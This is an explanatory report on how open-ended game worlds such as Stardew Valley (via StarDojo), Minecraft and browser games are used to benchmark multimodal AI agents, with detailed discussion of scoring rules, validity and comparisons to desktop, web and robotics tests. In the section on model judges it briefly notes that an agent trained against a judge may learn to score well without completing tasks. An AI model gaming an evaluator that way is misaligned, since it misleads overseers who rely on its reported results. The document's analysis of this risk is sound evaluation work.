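# Open-ended game worlds as tests of multimodal AI agents: coverage, small budgets and generalisation

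## How a game world is used to test an agent

A game-world benchmark is a test in which an AI model plays a video game, or a small part of one, while software records what it achieves. Games suit this purpose because they respond to every action, can be restarted repeatedly from the same point, and keep an exact record of what happened. Most recent tests use large models that take in images as well as text. Researchers test how well these models perceive a scene, plan, and keep acting sensibly over a long stretch in games such as Minecraft, Stardew Valley and NetHack, where achieving something useful can take hundreds or thousands of decisions.

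A multimodal model takes in images as well as text. On its own it only turns an input into an output, so it cannot press a key. Other software, called the harness, captures the screen, writes the prompt, reads the model's reply, carries out the chosen action and keeps notes on what has happened so far. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. An agent is an AI model and its harness, which together repeatedly observe an environment and act in it. A benchmark score always measures the model and harness together, even when a results table lists only the model's name.

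### One run, from start to finish

Stardew Valley is a popular two-dimensional farming game seen from above. The player restores a run-down farm by growing crops, raising animals, mining, trading and befriending the villagers. Each in-game day runs from 6 AM to 2 AM, and the character starts with 270 points of energy, which work uses up. *StarDojo* (Tan, Jiang et al., 2025) turns the game into a benchmark. It adds a modification that reads the game's internal variables and issues commands directly, so an agent needs no keyboard or mouse and many copies of the game can run at once.

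Each test is a task with one stated goal, a starting state and a rule for deciding success. In StarDojo, a task is a short entry in a text file. The entry for "clear 5 stone with pickaxe" gives the object (stone), the quantity (5), the tool (pickaxe), the saved game to load, the kind of success check and the difficulty (easy). The task's name is also the instruction given to the model. StarDojo loads the saved game, then runs any set-up commands in the entry. For example, a task about sowing cauliflower starts with a command that puts five cauliflower seeds in the character's inventory.

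The harness now collects an observation, which in the standard setting is a screenshot of 1280 by 720 pixels plus a block of text. The text covers health, energy, money, time and season, the item in hand, 36 inventory slots, any open menu, and the contents of a 7-by-7 square of tiles around the character. The harness adds a record of the previous step. Doors and exits to other maps usually appear only in the screenshot.

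The model replies with an action made up of one or two skills from a fixed menu, such as moving to a position, using the item in hand, choosing an inventory slot, crafting something or picking an option in a dialogue. For the stone task, it might choose the pickaxe and then use it to the left. StarDojo has ten skills, but Tan and colleagues withheld one that takes the character straight to a named place, to see whether agents could find their own way. The game pauses while the model produces its reply and resumes when the harness carries out the action. Human players get no such pause, and scores change when the experimenters remove the pause, the images or the text.

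After each action, an evaluator compares the game's internal variables with their earlier values to determine whether the character has made progress. This state check does not require anyone to watch the screen, and an agent gets no credit for wrongly believing it has finished. The run ends when the check finds the goal met or when the agent reaches the step cap, the maximum number of actions allowed. Tan and colleagues set the caps by rule of thumb at 30 steps for easy tasks, 50 for medium and 150 for hard. With two skills per action, an agent on an easy task can use at most 60 skills to find the stones, reach them and break them.

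A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The success rate is the share of runs that meet the task's success rule. Some benchmarks also report a progress score between 0 and 1, which gives partial credit for how far the agent got.

### Open-ended worlds and open-ended behaviour

Stardew Valley has no compulsory storyline. One player may try to get rich and another to marry a villager, and each can do so in many ways. This makes it an open-ended world, meaning one that permits many goals and many routes to each, with no single final score. Chess and most Atari games are not open-ended, because their rules or score define success.

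An agent shows open-ended behaviour when it sets its own goals, pursues them, and keeps finding new ones without being given them. An open-ended world allows such behaviour but doesn't require it. Tan and colleagues describe StarDojo in their paper's subtitle as benchmarking "open-ended behaviors", yet every task gives the agent its goal. The agent can still choose how to reach that goal. If it needs wood or money for a medium task, for example, it can obtain them in several ways. Even the long "Playthrough" task, which starts from an empty farm and can take hundreds of in-game days, has a fixed target of one million units of in-game currency. A high StarDojo score would therefore show that an agent can carry out instructions in a world that allows much else, but not whether it would find anything worth doing without them.

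### From Atari to suites of many games

The earliest of these tests used games with built-in scores. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which gave researchers a common way to connect programs to old Atari games. Two years later a DeepMind team trained neural networks to play dozens of these games from the pixels. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, group this work with later specialist agents for Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Each result showed how well a system could learn one game under one set of rules.

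Minecraft posed a different problem because it gives the player no score worth maximising. MineRL (2019) provided a large set of recorded human play for agents to learn from. MineDojo (2022) added thousands of tasks, along with videos and text about the game from the internet. Full Minecraft is slow to run and awkward to navigate in three dimensions, so Danijar Hafner built Crafter (2021), a small two-dimensional survival world with a list of 22 achievements. The NetHack Learning Environment (2020) uses a harder game. NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s that generates a new dungeon for each game and ends permanently when the character dies. A single game can last many thousands of moves.

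Before Voyager (2023), researchers mostly trained agents inside the game. Voyager skipped this training and used GPT-4, a general language model, to propose its own next goal in Minecraft, write a short program to reach it and store the programs that worked. This came closer to open-ended behaviour than most later work. But Voyager relied on ready-made commands for controlling Minecraft, and Tan and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to adapt to other games.

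Since late 2024, new test suites have tended to run one model on many games. BALROG combines NetHack with simpler text and puzzle environments. According to Epoch AI's BALROG page, each model gets 5 to 25 runs per task with different random seeds, and a run lasts from dozens to thousands of steps. lmgame-Bench uses six popular games and a harness with perception, memory and reasoning parts that the experimenter can switch on and off. GameWorld (2026) has 170 tasks in 34 browser games.

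*Game2Player* (2026) adds PlayerBench, a suite open to any game its makers could download, and compares models with people. Fifteen first-time players had success rates of 77.1% on GameWorld and 51.8% on PlayerBench. A nine-billion-parameter model trained to play games reached 29.4% and 15.0%.

Two other recent tests remove help that earlier ones gave the agent. ARC-AGI-3 puts the agent in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the goal as well as reach it. Luo and colleagues list GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models tested on it. *LiveCraft* (2026) returns to Minecraft and keeps the game running while the model decides what to do.

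### What StarDojo contains

StarDojo falls between the Minecraft benchmarks and the suites, as it uses a single game but covers many kinds of activity. It was designed for general multimodal models with no training in the game. Its 1,000 tasks fall into five categories: farming, crafting, exploration, combat and social interaction. Social tasks include shopping, conversation and gifts.

The difficulty levels differ in how much the agent must do for itself. In an easy task, such as harvesting one egg or walking to the bus stop, the character already has the necessary items and stands near the right place. A medium task, such as building a furnace, leaves the preparation to the agent, which may first have to gather ingredients or cross the map. Hard tasks, such as reaching the tenth floor of the mines or winning a set amount of a cat's friendship, usually combine several medium tasks and take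 several in-game days.

Running 1,000 tasks on a commercial model is expensive, so Tan and colleagues selected 100 tasks from the early part of the game to form StarDojo-Lite. Nearly all published scores are for this smaller set, which has 21 farming tasks, 14 crafting, 28 exploration, 12 combat and 25 social. The printed totals by difficulty are 56 easy, 23 medium and 21 hard, but the category rows in the same table add up to 56, 27 and 17. This discrepancy doesn't affect the overall success rate, but it slightly changes any rate quoted for medium tasks alone.

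### The 2025 results

Tan and colleagues tested seven models, with three runs per task. That makes 300 runs per model, and the published percentages convert back into whole numbers of successful runs:

| Model | Success rate | Successful runs (of 300) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 38 | 36 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7% | 32 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.3% | 31 | 27 | 4 | 0 |
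| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.7% | 23 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.0% | 21 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 6.7% | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.0% | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Across all seven models, 165 of the 177 successes came on easy tasks. The other twelve came on medium exploration tasks, which include gathering resources as well as travel. No model completed a hard task. The best score in the table is in effect a score on easy tasks, where GPT-4.1 succeeded in 21.4% of its runs.

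Success rates differ just as sharply between categories. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 11 of 42 crafting runs and 13 of 63 farming runs, but in only 4 of 75 social runs and 1 of 36 combat runs. Tan and colleagues attribute much of this to navigation. Farming tasks mostly happen on a small plot with the target in view, whereas a social task may require the agent to leave one map, cross another and find the right door. In combat, the difficulty is instead that monsters move and the agent has to react to them.

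Errors in visual understanding caused 42% of GPT-4.1's failures. Many target objects take up only about 10 by 10 pixels of the screenshot, and even when the model recognised one, it often got the object's position relative to the character wrong. Another 21% were errors in multimodal reasoning, where the model failed to combine its sources of information. It relied on a mistaken reading of the picture when the text gave the correct position, or proceeded as if its last action had worked. Errors in long-term planning caused a further 21%, typically because the model abandoned a reasonable plan too early or lacked knowledge of a recipe. The remaining 16% were errors in low-level control, such as a badly chosen action or a wrong parameter.

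When a run contained several errors, Tan and colleagues counted only the one that blocked further progress. An agent that fails to find a door never reaches the tasks beyond it, where it might also have planned badly, so the 21% share for planning errors may well understate how weak the model's planning was. The breakdown also covers only one model in one harness.

### Newer scores

Newer models have long since replaced all seven, and later work has raised the top score, but by less than one might expect from the pace of model releases.

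| Model | Harness | Success rate on StarDojo-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | StarDojo's own | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SPIKE | 17.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | SPIKE | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | SPIKE | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, text only | PhyAgentOS | 22.0% |

The first four rows come from *SPIKE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). SPIKE is a harness that reserves slow, compute-intensive planning for when something seems to have gone wrong, such as when the screen changes abruptly or progress stalls. Otherwise, a routine that needs less computation chooses the next action. With the same Qwen model, SPIKE scored 5.7 percentage points above StarDojo's original harness. The original harness with that newer model did no better than GPT-4.1 had the year before.

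The highest figure, from *PhyAgentOS* (2026), is not directly comparable with the others because its success checker accepts some partly completed crafting sequences that other harnesses reject. Nearly all of its lead over SPIKE comes from crafting, where it scores 50.0% against SPIKE's 23.8%. Without crafting, the published rates work out at 17.4% for PhyAgentOS (15 successes on 86 tasks) and 17.1% for SPIKE with Qwen (44 in 258 runs).

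The pattern by difficulty has changed less than the overall score. PhyAgentOS reached 37.5% on easy tasks, 3.7% on medium and zero on hard. Its mean progress score was 0.236, barely above its success rate, so if each success counts as 1, the failed runs averaged about 0.02. None of the models in these newer tests is among the strongest of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how those would do.

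### From a score to a conclusion

GPT-4.1's 12.7% result strictly covers only 300 runs on 100 tasks with the spring version of one model. People quote such a number because they want to know something broader, which takes three inferences to reach.

One assumption behind the benchmark is that its 100 early-stage tasks are a fair sample of what Stardew Valley demands, although they leave out fishing and the later regions entirely. Another is that three attempts at each task give a success rate close to the one that hundreds would give. This is hard to support with only one success in 36 combat runs.

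The largest extrapolation is from performance in the game to performance elsewhere, such as in another game, a desktop program or a week-long job. Luo and colleagues treat strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements, each needing its own evidence. A Stardew Valley score is evidence only of ability in Stardew Valley.

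## Deciding what to measure and how to score it

Nobody can directly observe whether an agent "handles open-ended worlds", so a designer has to decide what that ability consists of, choose tasks that require it, write a rule for scoring each run and average the scores. Even within a single game, what the final score shows about an agent depends on these choices. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a chain from a phenomenon to a task, a metric and a claim.

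StarDojo sets out to measure open-ended behaviour by the success rate on 100 errands. The errands don't test whether an agent can choose its own goals, the success rule doesn't measure how the agent completed an errand, and the average doesn't show how easy most of the completed errands were. Despite these gaps, the final claim is usually still worded as though it covered open-ended behaviour in general.

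Construct validity is how well a score reflects the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues examined it in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. "Open-ended" is also a contested concept, since it can describe the world, the agent's behaviour or both.

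### Leaving something out, or rewarding something else

A measure lacks content validity if it omits part of the ability it is meant to test. StarDojo-Lite, for instance, has no fishing tasks, so an agent that cannot fish would lose no points. Extra runs do not fix this, because a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

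A measure can also fail by rewarding something other than the skill it is meant to test. StarDojo's social score, for example, partly measures navigation. In Crafter, a small survival game with 22 achievements, the achievement for waking up after sleeping doesn't measure skill at the game. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), an agent that chose its actions at random unlocked it in 93.6% of episodes, while human experts unlocked it in only 73.0% of their games.

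Bean and colleagues recommend testing the unwanted skill separately. For the social tasks, an experimenter could run the same conversation twice, once with the villager beside the character and once with the villager across town. The difference between the two success rates would show how much navigation contributes to the failures.

A designer can also compare a benchmark's scores with scores on other tests. The benchmark's scores should correlate with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). If the claim is about useful work, its scores should also predict performance on that work. These checks need results from outside the benchmark. The designer chooses the scoring rule earlier, and that choice limits what the designer can learn from any later check.

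### Success by state check

The simplest scoring rule checks the game state and marks each run as a success or a failure. It always gives the same result for the same run and takes almost no effort to apply.

The drawback of this rule is that it ignores partial progress. An agent that clears four of the five stones gets the same zero as one that stands still. GPT-4.1 failed 262 of its 300 StarDojo runs, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between those failures. All seven models scored zero on the hard tasks, so those tasks can't be used to rank them. This loss of information when nearly every agent scores zero is called a floor effect.

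How well a state check measures success also depends on the condition its author wrote. The checker behind PhyAgentOS's high crafting score read the game state as accurately as the others did, but used a looser definition of success.

### Progress towards a target

Partial credit recovers some of the lost information. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, report both success and partial credit on 170 tasks, five for each of 34 browser games ranging from Flappy Bird and Tetris to a Minecraft clone. They modified every game so the evaluator could directly read variables such as score, coins and position. They tested 13 models, some with two kinds of control, for a total of 18 model–interface pairs. Each run allowed up to 100 actions, and the game paused while the model produced its reply.

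Their progress score for a run is:

progress = (best score reached − starting score) ÷ (target − starting score), clipped to the range 0–1

Suppose a task starts with 5 coins and has a target of 25. An agent that reaches 17 coins has progress of (17 − 5) ÷ (25 − 5) = 0.6. Clipping caps progress at 1 for an agent that overshoots the target.

Progress depends on the best value the agent has reached, so if it reaches 17 coins and then loses ten, its progress stays at 0.6. When the character dies, the software can restart the game and let the agent use the rest of its 100 actions, still keeping the best value so far. Ouyang and colleagues do this so that one early mistake doesn't ruin an otherwise competent run. That is a sensible aim, but the result describes the best of several attempts rather than a typical one.

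The effect can be large. Suppose a running game has ten obstacles, an agent has an even chance of clearing each one, and a failure ends the attempt. On a single attempt the agent clears one obstacle on average, for progress of 0.10. If it has ten attempts and keeps the best, the average rises to 3.7 obstacles, or 0.37. The agent is no more skilful, and its chance of clearing all ten obstacles in at least one of those attempts is still only about 1%. An agent that dies quickly also fits more attempts into the same number of actions.

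The results from April 2026 show a wide gap between the two measures. Each cell gives the lowest and highest figure among the 18 pairs.

| Genre | Games | Success rate | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 7 | 2.9–11.4% | 20.3–33.5% |
| Platformer | 8 | 15.0–25.0% | 24.4–41.2% |
| Puzzle | 7 | 2.9–28.6% | 26.1–56.2% |
| Runner | 8 | 25.0–32.5% | 49.0–55.6% |
| Simulation | 4 | 0–15.0% | 1.7–21.1% |
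| All | 34 | 12.4–21.2% | 30.6–41.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash Preview had the highest overall progress (41.9%) and success rate (21.2%). If each success counts as full progress, its failed runs averaged (41.9 − 21.2) ÷ (100 − 21.2), or about 26% of the way to the target. The same calculation gives 19% to 26% for the other pairs. The equivalent figure for PhyAgentOS on StarDojo was about 2%.

Many browser games have a counter that starts rising within a few actions, whereas a task such as harvesting one egg on a farm has no obvious halfway point. Partial scores therefore don't show that agents come much closer to succeeding in browser games than in farm tasks.

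The problem is clearest in the runner games, where every pair made about 50% progress, although the same models differed widely on puzzles. In several of these games, including Boxel Rebound and Cubefield, the character moves forward by itself, so an agent may gain some distance without doing anything useful. The main results include human players but no agent that presses keys at random, so it is hard to tell how much of that 50% required any ability. Hafner did include a random agent for Crafter, and its score of 1.6% is a baseline for the other scores.

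Success measures how often an agent finishes a task, and progress measures how far its best attempt got. In one run of the Minecraft clone, an agent collected 90% of the required resources before its actions ran out, which counts as a failure on success but scores highly on progress. The better measure depends on whether a partial result is useful for the purpose at hand. A wall with nine of its ten blocks may be good enough, but a recipe can't be made with only nine-tenths of its ingredients.

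Progress also gives every unit of the target equal weight, even when some are harder to reach. If the target is ten diamonds, the first may require a long series of tools and the next nine only a little more digging, yet each adds 0.1. In a running game that speeds up, the last stretch is the hardest. An average across 34 games therefore mixes scales that have little in common. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that agents make meaningful partial progress but are far from completing tasks reliably. The success rates show that the models tested are far from reliable, but the claim of meaningful partial progress would be better supported with a random baseline and a count of the attempts behind each best score.

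### Counting items and milestones

A designer who doesn't want to set a target can count what the agent achieves. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) counted the distinct items their Minecraft agent obtained. It found 63 within 160 prompting iterations (rounds of asking the model to write or revise a program), 3.3 times as many as the comparison agents. Collecting the same item again adds nothing to the count, so this measure favours an agent that keeps trying new things.

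But the game's item list determines what counts as "distinct". Planks from two kinds of tree count as two items, while a bridge or a well-planned house adds nothing to the count beyond the materials used to build it. The unit of effort also matters. One prompting iteration may run a program containing many movements, so 160 iterations cannot be compared with 160 actions in another benchmark.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how soon each agent made tools of wood, stone, iron and diamond. Each level depends on the one before, so these milestones add a measure of depth to the item count's measure of breadth. Voyager needed an average of 6 iterations to make a wooden tool, compared with 92 for the agent AutoGPT. It reached the diamond level in only one of three runs, and the comparison agents never did. This shows that Voyager could reach that level, but three runs are too few to estimate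 reliably how often it would.

### Crafter's score

Crafter combines counting with success rates. For each of the 22 achievements, Hafner calculates the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once, then combines the percentages with this formula:

S = exp[(1/N) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i, on a scale from 0 to 100, and N is 22. The formula adds 1 to each rate, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. A geometric mean is the Nth root of the product of the values, so a single very low value lowers it much more than it would lower an ordinary average.

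In an example with four achievements, agent A has success rates of 90, 90, 0 and 0 percent, and agent B has 60, 40, 10 and 5 percent. Agent A has the higher ordinary average, 45 against 28.75. The Crafter score adds 1 to each rate, takes the geometric mean and subtracts 1. A's values become 91, 91, 1 and 1, with a geometric mean of about 9.5 and a score of 8.5. B's become 61, 41, 11 and 6, with a geometric mean of about 20.2 and a score of 19.2. Agent B scores higher because it has some success at every achievement.

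Hafner argues that collecting a diamond 1% of the time instead of never is a meaningful advance, while collecting wood 95% of the time instead of 90% is not. In the formula, the diamond improvement doubles one of the multiplied values (from 1 to 2), and the wood improvement raises one by about 5% (from 91 to 96). On the logarithmic scale, the diamond improvement counts for thirteen times as much. It counts for more only because the rates are written as percentages. If they were written as fractions between 0 and 1, the wood improvement would raise the score more.

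The choice of average can change which agent ranks higher. Hafner compared PPO and Rainbow, two standard methods of learning from rewards. PPO had the higher Crafter score, 4.6% against 4.3%, but Rainbow collected more reward per episode, 5.0 against 4.2. An ordinary average of the published success rates also puts Rainbow ahead, 23.5% to 21.1%. Rainbow was much better at defeating zombies and eating cows, while PPO more often made wooden tools and collected stone. The margins are small compared with the variation between training runs, so neither method is clearly better, but a designer still has to decide which pattern of ability should score higher.

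The formula is risky with few runs. Hafner's rates come from all the episodes in a million steps of training, so a rate of 1% can be meaningful. With three runs per task, as in StarDojo, the lowest possible rate above zero is 33%. A single lucky success then multiplies that task's contribution by more than 34 and counts as a new skill.

### Asking a model to judge

None of these methods works well for an instruction such as "decorate the cave", because no variable in the game records whether a cave looks decorated. MineDojo included 1,560 creative tasks of this kind. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of them were repetitive or, like designing a transport system for a city, too hard even for people. The Minecraft benchmark it introduces has 3,452 basic tasks and uses a model judge, an AI model that scores a recording of each run.

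Before receiving any footage of play, the judge, GPT-4o, writes criteria for the task under six headings: task progress, action control, material usage, efficiency, error recognition and creative attempts. It then receives one frame in every 30 from the video, cites evidence for each heading and gives a score between 0 and 1. The game runs at 20 frames a second, so the judge receives one image for every 1.5 seconds of play.

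To check whether people agreed with the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected 500 recordings and had 20 expert players rate samples of them. Raters compared two recordings of the same task and could choose either one, call a tie or say that both were bad. The reported "91.5% alignment with human ratings" covers only the 236 pairs with a clear winner, which makes the test easier than the phrase may suggest. The figure is an F1 score, which combines how often the judge's picks were right with how many of the correct picks it found, averaged over all six headings. For task progress alone the score was 84.0, an average of results ranging from 62 on crafting tasks to 100 on survival and exploration tasks. An earlier automatic scorer, MineCLIP, averaged 34.6 on the same comparison.

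Agreement was weaker when the judge scored one recording at a time, which is closer to what a benchmark needs. The correlation between the judge and human raters was 0.78 for task progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The correlations between human raters were 0.83 and 0.69, so the judge came fairly close to human agreement, at least for ordinary recordings of this kind. However, a judge that is consistently too generous could still have a high correlation with human raters.

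Zheng and colleagues found the judge 8.1 times cheaper than human raters and 4.8 times faster at labelling 30 samples. We can't calculate the cost of a full benchmark from these ratios alone. A state check, once written, would be cheaper than either.

Judges also make mistakes. Voyager used GPT-4 to decide whether its agent had completed each goal, and the model sometimes failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. A judge can also accept something that merely looks finished. This becomes more likely if developers train an agent to raise the judge's score, since the agent may learn whatever scores well, whether or not it completes the task. MCU's software supports such training, but its agreement figures come from normal play by people and agents, so they do not measure how accurately the judge would score an agent that had learned to exploit it.

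### Behaviour nobody assigned

Open-ended behaviour includes choosing goals, exploring and inventing, and the scores described so far capture these unevenly.

Voyager comes closest to choosing its own goals. GPT-4 proposed each new task based on the agent's inventory, location and previous attempts. When Wang and colleagues replaced these proposals with a random sequence of tasks, the number of items the agent discovered fell by 93%, so the item count is sensitive to how well the agent chooses its tasks. But Wang and colleagues set the overall aim in the prompt, which was to discover as many diverse things as possible, and the score measured much the same thing.

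Exploration is easier to score when the agent has no goal. Crafter has a version without rewards, in which Hafner uses the same 22 achievements to measure what agents find. The two exploration methods he tested scored 2.0% and 2.1%, only slightly above the random agent. This scoring counts only discoveries that are on the list.

Invention is harder still to score. An agent that Hafner trained for 50 million steps dug tunnels, built bridges across lakes and blocked arrows with stones. None of these is among the 22 achievements, so they could raise the score only indirectly, by keeping the character alive or helping it reach something on the list. Hafner discovered them by examining the agent's behaviour. Unlike a fixed rule, a judge can credit a good result that the benchmark's designer did not foresee. But in individual ratings, MCU's judge agreed with people least on creativity, and people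 agreed less with one another about creativity than about progress.

An agent may also seem to discover something when it is recalling it. *Lomekwi* (2026) separates success into curiosity, recognition and efficiency. Its example is obtaining rotten flesh in Minecraft, which usually comes from zombies. Curiosity is the chance that the agent sees a zombie. Recognition is the chance that an agent that has seen one realises that zombies drop rotten flesh. Efficiency is the chance that it then kills one. If zombies are the only source, the success rate is the product of the three.

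Suppose one agent has values of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.5, and another has 0.2, 1 and 0.5. Both succeed 10% of the time, but the first explores widely and seldom understands what it finds, while the second already knows the answer and rarely explores. Voyager resembles the second agent in one respect, because GPT-4 had learned about Minecraft during training. *Lomekwi* notes that this makes recognition trivial. A state check could record when an agent meets a zombie and when it kills one. Recognition is harder to observe, and testing it properly requires rules that the model has not read about.

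A developer may reply that none of this matters, because users need agents to pursue assigned goals. Someone who asks an agent to reconcile a set of accounts does not want it to switch to a more interesting project. On this view, StarDojo's fixed goals are a strength, and an agent that ignores them to explore the mines should score zero. This is a good argument for measuring assigned tasks, which cover much of what people will want from agents.

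Many assignments leave most of the decisions open. An agent told to "earn one million" on an empty farm has to decide whether to grow crops, keep animals or mine, and a person who delegates a long project often expects the agent to notice opportunities and problems that the instructions didn't mention. Success on such a task is some evidence that the agent chose sensible intermediate goals, but not that it would choose worthwhile final goals. Testing that would require a task in which nobody gives the agent a final goal.

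## Choosing between game worlds and other test environments

Hardly any agent benchmark, whether it runs in a game, on a desktop or in a simulated kitchen, lets the agent choose its final goal. The environments differ more in how much planning a task takes, how much the agent has to see for itself, and what a run costs. A game can be a good test of planning or perception, but other environments now test some parts of both better, and a game that supplies screenshots may require less vision than it appears to.

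### Desktops and websites

In one desktop task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads a guide to the company's rules, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to charges on a bank's website and copies the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user before submitting.

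The task comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), which has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The agent receives screenshots and acts by clicking, typing or running code, for up to 500 steps. At the end, the evaluator checks files and website records against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A model judge's grading accounts for 11.5% of the total score. In the June 2026 results, the cost per task ranged from about $2.40 with MiniMax M3 to about $76 with Claude Opus 4.8. The best-scoring set-up cost about $72.40 per task, or roughly $7,800 for all 108 tasks.

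That set-up completed 20.6% of the tasks, and newer models do much better. On a revised set of tasks released in August, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 41.7% and scored 77.9% with partial credit, according to Anthropic figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a partial-credit score of 89.3% for the newer model on the OSWorld 2.1 tasks that run offline.

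The original OSWorld is much easier, and a typical task takes a person about two minutes. When Xie, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced *OSWorld*, people completed about 72% of its 369 tasks and the best model completed 12%. Its maintainers repaired faulty tasks in July 2025 and renamed it OSWorld-Verified. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and a system that also writes code 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Scores this high leave little room to separate the best agents.

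WebArena uses working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. One of its 812 tasks asks for the addresses of all international airports within a 50-kilometre drive of Carnegie Mellon University. The agent receives each page as text, a screenshot or both, depending on the harness, and it clicks, types and follows links. The evaluator may check the final web address, the contents of the page or the agent's answer. Steel.dev's *WebArena* (2026) leaderboard listed a best score of 74.3% in May, close to the human figure of 78.2%.

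Web tests can also be cheap. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) converted web pages into organised text and let GPT-5.6-Luna search and act on them. The agent completed 67.9% of WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark. Across the paper's two web-navigation benchmarks, a task took an average of 15 turns and cost about two cents.

Two related benchmarks are harder. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that depend on pictures, such as buying the cheapest red blanket in a shop. The best agent on Wizwand's *Web Navigation and Task Automation on VisualWebArena 910 tasks (Full)* (2026) leaderboard scored 58.3%, against 88.7% for people. *WebArena-Pro* adds audio and video across 20 websites, and the best agent tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps.

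### Households and robots

In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, a typical instruction is to heat an egg and put it on the dining table. The agent reads a description of the room and picks commands such as opening the fridge. The simulator then checks the egg's temperature and location. The best agents already succeed about 90% of the time, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

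BEHAVIOR-1K sets similar tasks for a simulated robot with cameras. Its 1,000 everyday activities include putting away Halloween decorations, and the agent has to control the robot's movements as well as decide what goes where. EmbodiedBench (2025) includes both household chores with ready-made commands and tasks that require small movements of a robot arm. A chore that takes five commands in a text simulator can take thousands of control steps with a robot, so the label "household task" is a poor guide to a test's difficulty.

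*RobotWorld* (2026) gives general multimodal models a set of robot tools and 84 tasks. Each of the five models tested attempted every task once, so the 420 runs cannot show whether a model fails a task reliably or was unlucky. On another simulated test, RoboDojo Sim, Anthropic reports 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Most such simulators pause until the next command, whereas events in a real kitchen would continue.

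### Software repair

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real bug reports in public software projects. In one, a user of the astronomy library Astropy reports that a function gives the wrong answer when one mathematical model is nested inside another. The project's programmers fixed this bug by changing a single line. The agent receives the report and the code as text, reads files, runs commands and edits the code. To succeed, its change must make a set of failing tests pass without breaking the others.

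SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that people checked for fairness. R&D World (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of them in June 2026 but 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that requires larger code changes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the newer FrontierSWE v2.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses software tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the human working time of tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Tasks from different projects can be compared by human working time but not by game steps, because planting a field may take a hundred steps in one harness and a single command in another.

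### Customer service and simulated businesses

In a tau-bench task, the agent works for an online shop, and a second model plays a customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no keyboard fits, the agent should exchange only the thermostat. The agent has the shop's rules and a set of database commands, and the evaluator compares the final database with the correct one. AutomationBench, a newer test of business workflows, leaves more room for improvement. Anthropic lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 53.9%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 51.4%.

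Vending-Bench is closer to Stardew Valley. The agent starts with $500, orders stock from suppliers by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee for its vending machine. Its score is the money it has after months of simulated trading. The balance has no maximum, so the score can't be converted into a success rate. More thinking does not always earn more money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 notes that the model did best at its "high" effort setting, not at the maximum.

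### The environments compared

Two of the costs in the table are estimates. The one for StarDojo is based on an assumed 4,000 input tokens (small units of text or image) and 2,000 output tokens per step. The output figure is about what Opus 4.8 wrote per step in OSWorld 2.0. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a step would cost 3.2 + 8 = 11.2 cents. A run would cost $3.36 if it reached the 30-step cap and $16.80 if it reached the 150-step cap.

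A Vending-Bench run uses more than 20 million tokens, mostly because the model rereads its history. If all 20 million were input tokens, they would cost $160 at full price, or $4 at the discounted price for text the provider has stored from an earlier request.

| Environment | What the agent receives | One action | Length | Success check | Does the world move while the agent thinks? | Cost of a run | Best 2026 result |
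|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarDojo-Lite | Screenshot and text | One or two skills, such as using a tool | Up to 30–150 steps | Game variables | No | $3–17 (estimate) | 22.0% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Screenshot | Click, keystrokes or code | 1.6 hours for a person | Checkpoints on the final state | In a few tasks | $2–76 | 41.7% complete, 77.9% partial |
| WebArena | Page text, screenshot or both | Click, type or follow a link | Often 15–30 turns | Answer, address or page contents | No | 2–4 cents with a small model | 74.3% |
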